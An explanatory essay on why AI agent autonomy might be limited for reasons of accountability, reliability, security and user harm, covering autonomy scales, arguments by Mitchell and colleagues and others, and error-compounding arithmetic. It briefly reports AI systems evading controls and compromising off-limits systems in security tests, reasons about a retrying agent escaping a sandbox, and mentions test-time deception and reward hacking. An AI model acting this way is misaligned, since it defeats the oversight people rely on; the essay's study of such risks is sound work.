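# Reasons to limit AI agent autonomy that do not assume AI has goals: accountability, reliability, security and harm to users

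## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to limit its autonomy?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. If a traveller's flight is cancelled, the model can summarise passenger rights or draft a complaint, but the traveller has to do the rest. An agent that runs on the same model can log in to the airline's site and change the booking. Autonomy here means how much of what the agent does goes ahead without a person choosing or approving it, and does not imply that the agent has a mind.

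Many people think that agents should have less autonomy than their makers could give them, but for different reasons. The best-known worry is misalignment, in which a system acts against the intent of its developer or user. The most dramatic version assumes that AI systems will have goals of their own. Other researchers favor limits for more ordinary reasons that do not depend on this assumption. Mistakes accumulate over long tasks, outsiders can hijack an agent, users get hurt, and it is unclear who is responsible for the damage. Weighing these reasons requires a rough understanding of how an agent works and where limits could be applied.

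### The agent loop

Agents run on a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, an agent that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first built for programming. The program puts the user's request into a prompt, which is the text sent to the model, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control goes back to the user.

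The model only outputs text, and ordinary software carries out the actions the text requests, such as changing a file or moving money from a bank account. Whoever writes that software can therefore add a check before an action is carried out. Each result is added to the model's input for the next step, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. If the model misreads a page early on, the misreading can still be in the prompt much later.

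Suppose an airline cancels a Tuesday flight, and the passenger types "get me there by Wednesday noon and sort out the hotel." On the first pass through the loop, the model requests the email tool, and the program returns the airline's notice and the old booking. Someone has already decided, perhaps without thinking about it, to give the agent the whole mailbox when one forwarded message would have been enough. On the second pass, the model requests a flight search, and the program returns a list of flights. The passenger could choose from the list. Otherwise the model's output determines the flight and settles matters the request left open, such as whether to leave at six o'clock to save ninety dollars.

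At the payment step, the program can show the fare and wait for the passenger's approval, or charge the stored card at once. Cancelling the old hotel room may forfeit a deposit, and the agent can either draft the cancellation for the passenger to send or send it itself. Finally, the passenger's calendar may show a meeting on Wednesday morning, and the model may write an email asking the other people to move it, though nobody requested one. The passenger might have ruled this out beforehand, might be asked about it, or might learn of it afterwards from the agent's closing message. The software can be set to involve a person at any of these points without any change to the model.

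Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. Both use a language model, but in a workflow a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance, such as searching for flights, showing the list and then taking payment. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the task will need, and something simpler wherever that is enough.

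### Five levels, from a text processor to a system that writes its own code

Autonomy has more degrees than the two categories of workflow and agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into five levels by how far the model's output determines which parts of the program run and in what order. All four authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An earlier version of the scale, in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), gives more detail on what the developer and the system each control at every level. The table draws on both versions, and its last column applies the scale to the cancelled flight.

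| Level | What people control | What the system controls | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor: the model has no effect on program flow | What the program can do, when and how | Nothing beyond the text it produces | The program displays the model's summary of the airline's notice |
| Router: the model determines basic flow | What the program can do, and how | When each function runs | The model's output sends the case down a "refund" path or a "rebook" path |
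| Tool call: the model determines how a function runs | What the program can do, and when | How it does it | At a fixed point in the script, the model's output picks a search tool and fills in dates and airports |
| Multi-step agent: the model controls repetition and whether to continue | Which general functions exist | Which to use, when and how | The loop described above |
| Fully autonomous agent: the model creates and runs new code | At most, the general functions | Everything else | The hotel's site has no ready-made tool, so the system writes a program to operate the site and runs it |

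The two versions differ slightly on who controls a fully autonomous agent. In the earlier version, the developer defines the agent's general functions, while the paper lists only the system as being in control.

The top level is harder to apply, because the paper describes it in two ways. The short description in the table would make Codex fully autonomous, since Codex routinely writes and runs new code. But Mitchell and colleagues also define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and executes its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with rules about which files it may change and whether it can reach the network. Under that definition, Codex belongs at the top level only when nothing confines what its code can do. The definition seems the better reading, since the paper's objection is to systems that could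 override human control. However, it makes a product's level harder to determine, because the constraints may cover only some of its tools. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the tool that Codex itself supplies for running commands, and tools that users add from elsewhere have to enforce their own safeguards.

The scale also doesn't measure whether an agent needs approval to act. An agent that stops for approval before every payment and one that never stops both count as multi-step agents.

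### Autonomy is a matter of degree, and partly a choice

Mitchell and colleagues treat the levels as points on a sliding scale, so a system can be more or less of an agent. Where a system falls depends partly on what its model can do, since a model that loses track after three steps cannot usefully run for thirty. It also depends on how the system is designed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts agents by the role left to the user, calls autonomy a "deliberate design decision". To support this, it describes how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, would run at five different levels. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while at the highest the user only watches.

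The essay also separates autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking. An agent with dozens of tools that consults its user before each use has low autonomy. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, makes the same distinction. Tools define an agent's "action space", the set of things it can do, and autonomy depends on how somebody has configured the system. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa seek the user's input at most steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work through many steps from one request and has a setting that skips permission checks altogether.

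By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by around 750 sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of uninterrupted work also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jump at each new model. Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Anthropic sells the product and so has an interest in that conclusion, and it admits that the length of uninterrupted work is a rough measure, because a better model may finish the same work sooner. Still, the smooth increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy depends only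 on capability.

If autonomy is partly a choice, people can choose less of it, and there are several places to do so:

- A limit on access fixes which accounts, files and tools the agent can reach at all, so that a rebooking agent might see the airline's messages and nothing else in the mailbox.
- A limit on actions fixes what the agent may do with the things it can reach, for instance read and draft emails but never send them.
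- A limit on run length stops the loop after a set number of steps or a set time.
- An approval requirement holds certain actions, such as payments, until a person agrees to them.
- A limit on development binds the companies themselves, as in the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

Strictly speaking, the limits on access and actions narrow what an agent can do but leave it as free as before within that range. In practice, they also return some decisions to people. An agent without access to a payment card has to leave payment to the passenger, who therefore gets a final look at the fare. Limits of some kind are already common. Anthropic estimates that 80% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' use of its models came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person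 involved in some way. These figures are approximate because Claude classified the calls using only the context visible in each one.

### Assigned goals and own goals

Writers on agents routinely call them "goal-directed", which can mislead because a goal could be either assigned or the system's own. An assigned goal is the task a person gives the agent, such as arriving by Wednesday noon. A goal of the system's own would be one it pursued whatever its task. Mitchell and colleagues mean assigned goals when they describe agents as goal-directed systems: "given a goal", an agent breaks it into subtasks and carries them out. The subtasks are goals only in a thin sense. The agent checks the hotel's cancellation policy because it matters to the rebooking, and stops looking for cancellation policies once the passenger has a room.

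Proactive agents are a less clear case. Hugging Face gives the example of a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running out, without its owner's knowledge. But somebody set the system up to keep the refrigerator full, and each purchase serves that standing task, just as a smart thermostat turns on the heating without an instruction each time. An agent can therefore act unprompted, and do things its user would have forbidden, with no goal beyond the one it was given. An agent might show evidence of a goal of its own if it tried to keep its access to accounts after its job was over, whatever the job was.

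A goal sceptic is a researcher who denies that current AI has its own goals, or who holds that the case for limits does not depend on AI having them. Mitchell and colleagues fall into this group. They note that philosophers commonly explain an action by the beliefs and desires behind it, and that AI agents "are not known to have mental states" of that sort. In their earlier post, they wrote that describing an agent as knowing or intending something is a convenient shorthand and does not entail that the system has a mind.

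### What people use agents for in late 2026

People still assign agents mostly software work. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that software and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Anthropic counted tool calls and found that nearly half were for software engineering, while business analysis, customer service, sales and finance accounted for a few per cent each. Over the period Stein studied, tools that alter something, by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use to 65%, while the share of tools that only read or analyse fell. Stein infers use from downloads and cannot see whether a downloaded tool ever runs.

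*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not developers. These users delegate documents, data analysis and correspondence. In a sample of individual users, the share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An automated classifier estimated those hours, and the figures count requests whether or not the work was done correctly. In the four weeks to mid-June 2026, 17.3% of active users on business accounts used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those on personal plans.

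Errands like the cancelled flight are a newer and much smaller business. At the start of 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back from agents that make purchases on their own. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, which both offer to book trips, order food and shop. Few people have used them for this. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in the week of Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of a total of 320 million rides and deliveries. Airbnb's chief executive called the number of bookings through agents immaterial. Uber's chief executive pointed out that a customer typically needs 50 seconds to order a ride, which leaves little time for an agent to save.

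Agents may be better suited to tedious chores. Journalist Jeremy Caplan, who was testing a dozen agents, writes in *How I'm Using AI Agents* (2026) that in one week they booked his train tickets, briefed him on overnight emails and found a contract he had overlooked. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks and save money* (2026) describes an executive coach in San Francisco whose agent processes her online returns, which she used to neglect, and got her $250 back.

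## Who argues for limits without believing that agents have goals, and how does the argument run?

Goal sceptics agree that people should keep control over what AI agents do, but they differ in how far their scepticism goes. Some think it is a mistake to speak of a machine having its own aims at all. Others say only that nobody has shown such aims to exist. Still others accept that AI systems sometimes behave deceptively and doubt only that this will end in catastrophe. These differences matter because an argument for limits that rests on denying that AI has goals fails if AI turns out to have them, while an argument that never mentions goals is unaffected.

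### How much the sceptics deny

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, goes furthest in denying that agents have goals of their own. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the slides for a keynote to a conference of agent researchers, Bryson (2026) writes that the robot that proactively determines its own behaviour is "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". Her view comes partly from building such machines. In the designs she worked on in the 1990s, separate modules let the system sense and act, and a structured plan set the priorities among them, so any autonomy the system displayed came from the plan. In a pilot study of a humanoid robot, she and her colleagues found that making its workings visible helped people understand it and gave them a stronger sense that humans were in control.

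Nobody writes out a language model's priorities in this way, so the older systems are an imperfect guide to today's agents. Bryson answers that companies engineer language models too. They build a model from a large amount of human culture, train "guardrails" to suppress bad outputs, and run it for enormous numbers of users. That is a good reason to hold the companies responsible, but it doesn't settle whether training has left something goal-like inside the model, since engineers can produce things they did not intend.

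Bryson's case for control is about responsibility, so it does not depend on settling that question. On her account, members of a society assign responsibility to one another as peers, whereas an AI system is a corporate product that people often use to blur who is accountable. In the abstract of the keynote, she describes experienced builders of agents looking on "in horror" as ordinary users hand over passwords and credit cards to systems no one has validated. She thinks this can be fixed. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou had argued that the legal and technical problems of keeping control are fairly well understood, and that the hard part is finding the political will to assign accountability. Her 2026 chapter for a NATO series is titled *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*. Her position in the keynote amounts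 to a condition on access, and she does not propose a ceiling on autonomy there. Before a system gets access to something like a credit card, someone should have tested it and someone should be accountable for it.

Other writers share the worry about accountability. A feature on AIhub, *The Accountability Vacuum*, argues that treating an agent's ability to run unaided as moral agency lets people deflect responsibility. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) calls for "bounded autonomy without granting personhood", with everything an agent does traceable to the person who authorised it.

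Mitchell and colleagues deny much less than Bryson does. They say only that agents are not known to have mental states, which leaves open that some system might have them. They therefore avoid claims about agency and write about autonomy, which an observer can describe by looking at who controls which part of a program. They also have one less benefit to weigh against the risks, because they find no philosophical support for valuing agents' freedom in itself, which one might do if agents had genuine agency.

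The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI as a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They do not deny that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true size of the risk may be zero and that further research could find out whether it is. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that have not happened yet.

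Critics of the essay reply that AI belongs with nuclear war in this comparison, because the outcome depends on countless decisions about how to use the systems, some of them malicious. They add that even a small probability deserves attention if the loss would be large enough. The reply seems right about the overall risk from AI, but less clearly right about the narrower question of whether a given way of training models produces dangerous goals, which research could in principle answer.

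None of these positions depends on thinking that agents work badly. Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of Useful AI* grants that current products can write code and keep rewriting it until it runs, but holds that the critics' underlying concerns remain. A sceptic who confused doubt about goals with doubt about capability would have to concede more with every new model.

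### The argument of Mitchell and colleagues

The fullest version of the case comes from Mitchell and colleagues. They do not number their steps, but the argument comes apart into six claims:

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the less control people have over what it does.
2. The language models inside agents make errors and behave inconsistently, in ways that developers cannot predict well.
3. When people have less control, more of these errors turn into harm, and attackers have more to exploit. Risk to people therefore rises with autonomy.
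4. An agent that writes and runs code without limits could override whatever human control remains.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.
6. People should not build a system with many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit when a better-balanced alternative is available.

The paper concludes that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. It still accepts semi-autonomous agents, though how favourably their benefits compare with their risks depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the kind of human involvement. The paper does not state the sixth claim, but the conclusion does not follow without it. None of the listed claims mentions the agent having goals of its own.

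Mitchell gave an example of how the harm comes about in an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025). Some people use an agent to summarise their email, and others use one to write social media posts that attract attention. An agent that did both could publish something a friend had written in confidence, and could add invented details that sounded plausible because the rest was true. Each function is useful separately, and the harm does not require the agent to want anything. Mitchell said developers cannot make well-informed predictions about a model's output because they do not have a good grasp of what was in its training data.

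*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) has a very similar title to the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, but its case relies partly on AI having goals. The first of its twelve arguments is that an AI system might replace its assigned goal with one that threatens humanity. The next seven concern misaligned values, such as deception and sidestepping human control. The paper defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that wrote unlimited code to complete a task somebody had given it would not meet this definition, but Mitchell and colleagues would consider it fully autonomous. The two papers would therefore ban different systems.

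### Fourteen values

The claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on a review of products and literature. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they bring, from sources including industry surveys, case studies of systems in use and news articles. They drew up a list of fourteen values that recurred in these sources, then considered how higher levels of autonomy would affect each one, using the five-level scale that runs from a simple text processor to an agent that writes its own code.

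Each value carries one or two of three marks. The first is for inherent risk, which comes from the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy. The second is for amplified risk, which grows with autonomy. The third is for values where more autonomy brings both more risk and more opportunity.

| Marks | Values | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security | An agent with access to a bank account for shopping could also drain the account |
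| Inherent and amplified | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | A model's mistake leads to the wrong tool, and later steps build on the result |
| Two-sided | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance | An agent gets more done, but people lose time finding and repairing its errors |
| Inherent and two-sided | Equity, sustainability | Agents might find new ways to address environmental problems, while their models use energy and water |

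Nine of the fourteen values carry the mark for growing risk, and five are two-sided. This count makes the case look stronger than the method can support. Each mark records only the direction of a change, so a small rise in one kind of risk counts the same as a large rise in another. The values also overlap. Mitchell and colleagues explain the growing risk to trust by pointing to problems with accuracy, privacy, safety, security and other values on the list, so some of the same harms appear more than once.

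Some of the marks are debatable. The paper says that humanlikeness brings benefits and risks at every level of agent, yet marks it as a risk that grows with autonomy. A more detailed table in the appendix marks it as both a benefit and a risk. Under safety, the paper mentions robots that could defuse bombs or work in hazardous factories, which looks like a benefit that more autonomy might increase, but the mark records only the risk. These problems don't make the overall direction wrong, and several of the marks have clear mechanisms behind them, as in the email example. But the review covers what people hope and fear from agents, and does not measure how often the fears come true.

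### From rising risk to a ban

Even if risk rises with autonomy, that alone doesn't justify setting a limit at any particular point. The risk of a crash also rises with a car's speed, but people set speed limits by weighing the added danger against the time saved, or by looking for a speed at which the danger suddenly gets much worse.

The weighing of benefits against risks is the less convincing part of the case. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, but their appendix lists benefits at that level for six of the fourteen values, including the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. They could answer that a semi-autonomous agent would deliver most of the same benefits. This may well be true, but they do not compare the top two levels in any detail. Such a comparison would also have to allow for human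 error, since they concede that people are inconsistent because of mood, hunger and lack of sleep. Removing a supervisor who is less accurate than the agent could reduce some risks, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy is strongest when the system's accuracy stays the same.

The case for a sudden worsening is stronger. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at the first four levels developers control which code the agent can use, so they can prevent whole classes of harm in advance, for instance by blocking communication with outsiders. An agent at the next level, which creates and runs new code, can open a security breach that no developer foresaw. The extra autonomy removes the control that developers had used to limit harm, which is a reason to draw a line at this level rather than a lower one.

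However, this reason applies only when nothing else confines the code. In the interview, Mitchell warned most strongly about agents that run their own code outside a sandbox, where people have removed every constraint and "can't know how it will act". Hugging Face runs agents in sandboxes, though Mitchell added that sandboxes are not fully secure and that the field needs better ways to certify them. The argument therefore supports a ban on running unconfined code much more strongly than a ban on every agent that writes code.

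That narrower ban is still worth having, but the paper's title is about development, and nearly all the harms it lists happen when someone puts an agent to use. This leaves open why a laboratory should not build an unconfined agent and study it on an isolated machine. Mitchell and colleagues might not object to that, since the isolation is itself a constraint. If they did, they would also need to claim that systems which exist tend to get released. Mitchell comes close to saying this in the interview, where she says that a company may want to act responsibly, but its users will go to a competitor if it is slow. If competition works like that, rules that apply only when an agent is put to use may come too late.

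Mitchell and colleagues also consider arguments for full autonomy. Supporters have argued that complete artificial agents would help people understand human intelligence, or that artificial general intelligence, which some of them expect to be fully autonomous, could help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops such an intelligence, humans should always keep some control over it, but this only restates their conclusion. A better reply would be that work on climate change does not obviously require an AI system that nobody can stop, so supporters need to name a benefit that only full autonomy can deliver.

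The paper closes with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example illustrates well how a machine without goals can be dangerous, since the faulty warning could have started a war. It supports a more modest limit than a ban, which is that people should check a machine's output before acting on it when the stakes are very high.

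### Control without a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. They write that there will be an "ever-present temptation" to remove human involvement between tasks and let an AI system do larger pieces of work from end to end. They think this would make the work less safe because people would find it harder to see what was happening and to intervene.

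After a flight is cancelled, a traveller who asks an agent for a list of flights, picks one and then asks for a hotel sees the state of the trip after each step, whereas one who delegates the whole trip sees only the finished itinerary. If the agent misreads the date, the first traveller would see the mistake in the list of flights, but the second would see it only after the money has been spent. This reasoning applies even if the agent doesn't write its own code, so it gives a reason for caution well below the level of autonomy at which Mitchell and colleagues set their limit.

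Narayanan and Kapoor regard requiring a person's approval at every step as an extreme that either wastes the benefit of automation or turns the person into a rubber stamp. They regard leaving safety decisions entirely to a well-trained model as the opposite extreme. Most of the useful measures fall in between. Monitoring lets a person step in when a system departs from expected behaviour. A circuit breaker, like the kind that halts a stock exchange, stops operations automatically once some threshold is passed. Under the security rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that mistakes are easier to undo.

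Nearly all of this is control over how people deploy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that restrict who may have powerful models, such as export controls, licences to build AI or bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. Concentrating models in a few companies would also give many products the same weaknesses. A universal ban on fully autonomous agents is slightly different because it would not reserve them for a few people or companies, but it would face the same enforcement problem. An agent's limits depend largely on the software around the model, and someone who already has the model can rewrite that software at home.

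Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control of AI largely because of market pressure, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They expect regulation to fill the gaps. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and was heading for closure in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However, four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and market pressure was not the only cause. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence.

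Their essay also gives the best counterexample, social media companies, which did not face the same pressure because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Harms from agents could be easy or hard to trace. A customer whose agent books the wrong hotel notices and may cancel the subscription. But if the agent publishes a friend's private email, the friend never chose the agent and may not find out which program was responsible. Markets seem likely to discipline the first sort of failure much better than the second, where Mitchell's pessimism about competition is most convincing.

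Critics also question, more generally, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in gradual adoption. The two argue that a system earns access to important decisions by performing well in less important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would soon be taken out of use. Critics reply that people already give AI systems access without waiting for proof that they perform well, for instance by letting them answer messages without review. The remark about passwords and credit cards by Bryson, another goal sceptic, supports this reply. A system that works nearly all the time can also pass every commercial test and still do great damage on the rare occasion when it fails.

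Narayanan and Kapoor consider control tractable partly because they expect people working with AI to remain about as capable as AI alone in most areas. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Critics point out that AI systems have since overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and have been gaining on the best human forecasters, which casts doubt on that prediction. If it and similar predictions fail, human oversight will become harder, which would weaken the case for relying on it and strengthen the case for narrow access and reversible actions, which work even when the supervisor is less capable than the AI.

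### The charge of smuggling in goals

A critic might suspect that the argument relies on goals after all. When Mitchell and colleagues discuss how individually safe operations could combine to do harm, they compare the problem to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The standard example is a machine that takes over the world's resources because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, separates the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of possible goals from the further claim that superintelligent agents would actually pursue it. Both claims are about agents with goals, so the comparison is odd in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, which avoids attributing mental states to AI.

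The comparison is loose, and the argument works without it. In Mitchell's example of the email agent, two functions that are harmless separately cause harm together, as two safe medicines can. This problem is common in engineering, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of goals.

A further answer concedes that the paperclip machine has a goal, but one that somebody assigned by telling it to make paperclips. The machine is dangerous because it pursues this goal with great persistence and no common sense. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of misalignment, which traces the problem to the difficulty of specifying an objective completely. They cite a boat-racing program that learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. A goal sceptic can accept that such things happen, and worry about them, without supposing that the program wanted anything beyond the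 score it was trained to obtain.

Recent behaviour makes the charge harder to dismiss. According to Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI systems had evaded technical controls during security tests, collaborated through unauthorised channels and compromised systems they were not supposed to reach. People naturally describe such conduct in terms of aims and plans. Some philosophers hold that having goals is just behaving in ways that such descriptions usefully predict. On that view, the systems had goals of some kind, even if only ones that served the assigned task, and a sceptic who denies this is disagreeing only about how to use the word "goal".

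The usual reply is that the behaviour causes the harm, however one explains it. If a program publishes private emails, the people who wrote them suffer the same loss whether the cause was a misreading, an attacker's instruction or a desire to embarrass them. The reply succeeds as a defence of limits in general, because an agent without access to the mailbox cannot publish what is in it, whatever theory of its mind is correct. It also explains why Mitchell and colleagues' agnosticism about goals is a strength. If someone showed that agents have goals of their own, all six claims in the paper could still stand, and there would be an additional reason for the ban.

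But the explanation does affect how much protection a limit provides. If a sandbox has a flaw that lets through one attempt in a thousand, a program that hits the barrier once by accident has a 0.1% chance of getting out. A program that keeps trying new routes because the barrier blocks its task has about a 63% chance of getting out within a thousand attempts, if the attempts are independent. The second program needs no goal of its own, only an assigned one and a tendency to retry. Even so, someone who thinks of agent failures only as random slips will underestimate the danger.

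The explanation also affects what people can learn from good behaviour. A long clean record is good evidence that failures are rare, at least on similar tasks, if failures are ordinary errors, but it is much weaker evidence if a system can behave well under test and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using AI to detect it. They may be right, but their proposal that systems should earn greater responsibility through good performance depends on it, while a fixed limit on access does not.

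## How do small errors add up over a long chain of actions?

Ordinary mistakes are one of the main worries for people who doubt that AI has goals. Any single mistake may be unlikely, but an agent can take dozens of steps to rebook a cancelled flight, and a wrong date near the start can ruin the trip. A small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of failure overall, though the simple arithmetic behind this rests on assumptions that real agents only partly meet.

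### The basic formula

Suppose a task takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, the chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and about a 37% chance of completing 100.

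Besides independence, the formula assumes that p stays the same throughout, that nobody repairs a mistake, and that any mistake ruins the whole task. The last assumption fails for work that comes in separate pieces. An agent that processes 100 unrelated refunds at 99% each will probably get at least one wrong, but the other customers still get their money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a research organisation in Berkeley, makes a similar distinction when it says that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task. But when a single mistake is enough to cause the harm, such as sending a confidential email to a stranger, pⁿ is the relevant figure even if the jobs are unrelated.

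Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized the formula, using it in 2023 to argue that language models of the current kind are "doomed". He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land. LeCun applied the formula to tokens (words or parts of words), which these models write one at a time. With a 1% error rate per token, a model would have less than one chance in 1,000 of writing 700 correct tokens, which is about a page. Models routinely write working programs much longer than that, so either the error rate is far below 1% or many errors are harmless or repairable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the formula's inaccuracy to its assumption that errors are independent, which clearly does not hold for a model that takes its own earlier output into account at every token.

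### Catching and repairing mistakes

Agents often recover from their mistakes. For example, when a program returns an error message, the message goes into the agent's prompt and the agent tries something else. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step is e, and the agent repairs a share d of its mistakes before they do any harm. The rate of unrepaired mistakes is then e(1 − d). With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, repairing 90% of the mistakes raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%, as much as cutting the error rate to 0.1% would.

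In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues measured how often agents correct their own errors without help. They marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents at work. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in browser and desktop programs, and from 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. Half of the recoveries the researchers could time took no more than two or three steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from fewer than 19% of its faulty steps.

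If the error rate were 1%, these repair shares would give chances of 64%, 51% and 44% of getting through 100 steps. These are better than 37% but still far below 90%. All of the models are behind the leading ones of late 2026, though, and recovery seems to be improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors in browser and desktop programs, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

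The same recordings give a rough test of whether one unrepaired error ruins a task. Among tasks in which agents made errors, they completed 60.0% when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Some errors must have been harmless, since agents completed some tasks without recovering from any, but these rates fit the idea that one remaining error is usually enough to spoil the result. However, the tasks with partial recovery may have been harder, because each run must have contained at least two errors.

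If a system can repair its mistakes, its chance of success need not fall towards zero as a task gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, contrasts LeCun's formula with a model in which a system moves back and forth between being on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability 1% at each step and gets back with probability 20%, its chance of being on track settles at about 95% (0.20 divided by 0.21), however long the task. The decline returns if some mistakes can't be repaired. If one mistake in ten is permanent, the chance of avoiding a permanent mistake is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

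In a long task, the rate of irreversible mistakes matters more than the overall rate. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make more mistakes reversible. It regularly saves copies of the agent's prompt and environment, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try again with information from the failed attempt. The system raised success rates on long engineering tasks, but it depends on controlling the environment. It can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or recover a forfeited hotel deposit.

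In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took error correction much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

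For each move, the researchers made fresh calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with only the strategy, the current position and the previous move in the prompt. Their program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. The system made every move correctly. A three-vote lead was enough because, if each answer is right with probability p and errors are independent, the winning answer is wrong with a probability of about ((1 − p)/p)³. For p = 99.9%, that is about one in a billion.

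The puzzle suits this method unusually well because each move has one right answer once the strategy is fixed, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Voting also fails if separate calls keep making the same mistake, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Most importantly, the system had very little autonomy. The researchers decided in advance what each call would do and in what order, which makes the system a workflow rather than an agent by Anthropic's distinction. Errors don't have to accumulate even over a million steps, but here people prevented that by letting the model decide only the next move.

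### Half-lives

Most tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The agent may finish much sooner than a person would.

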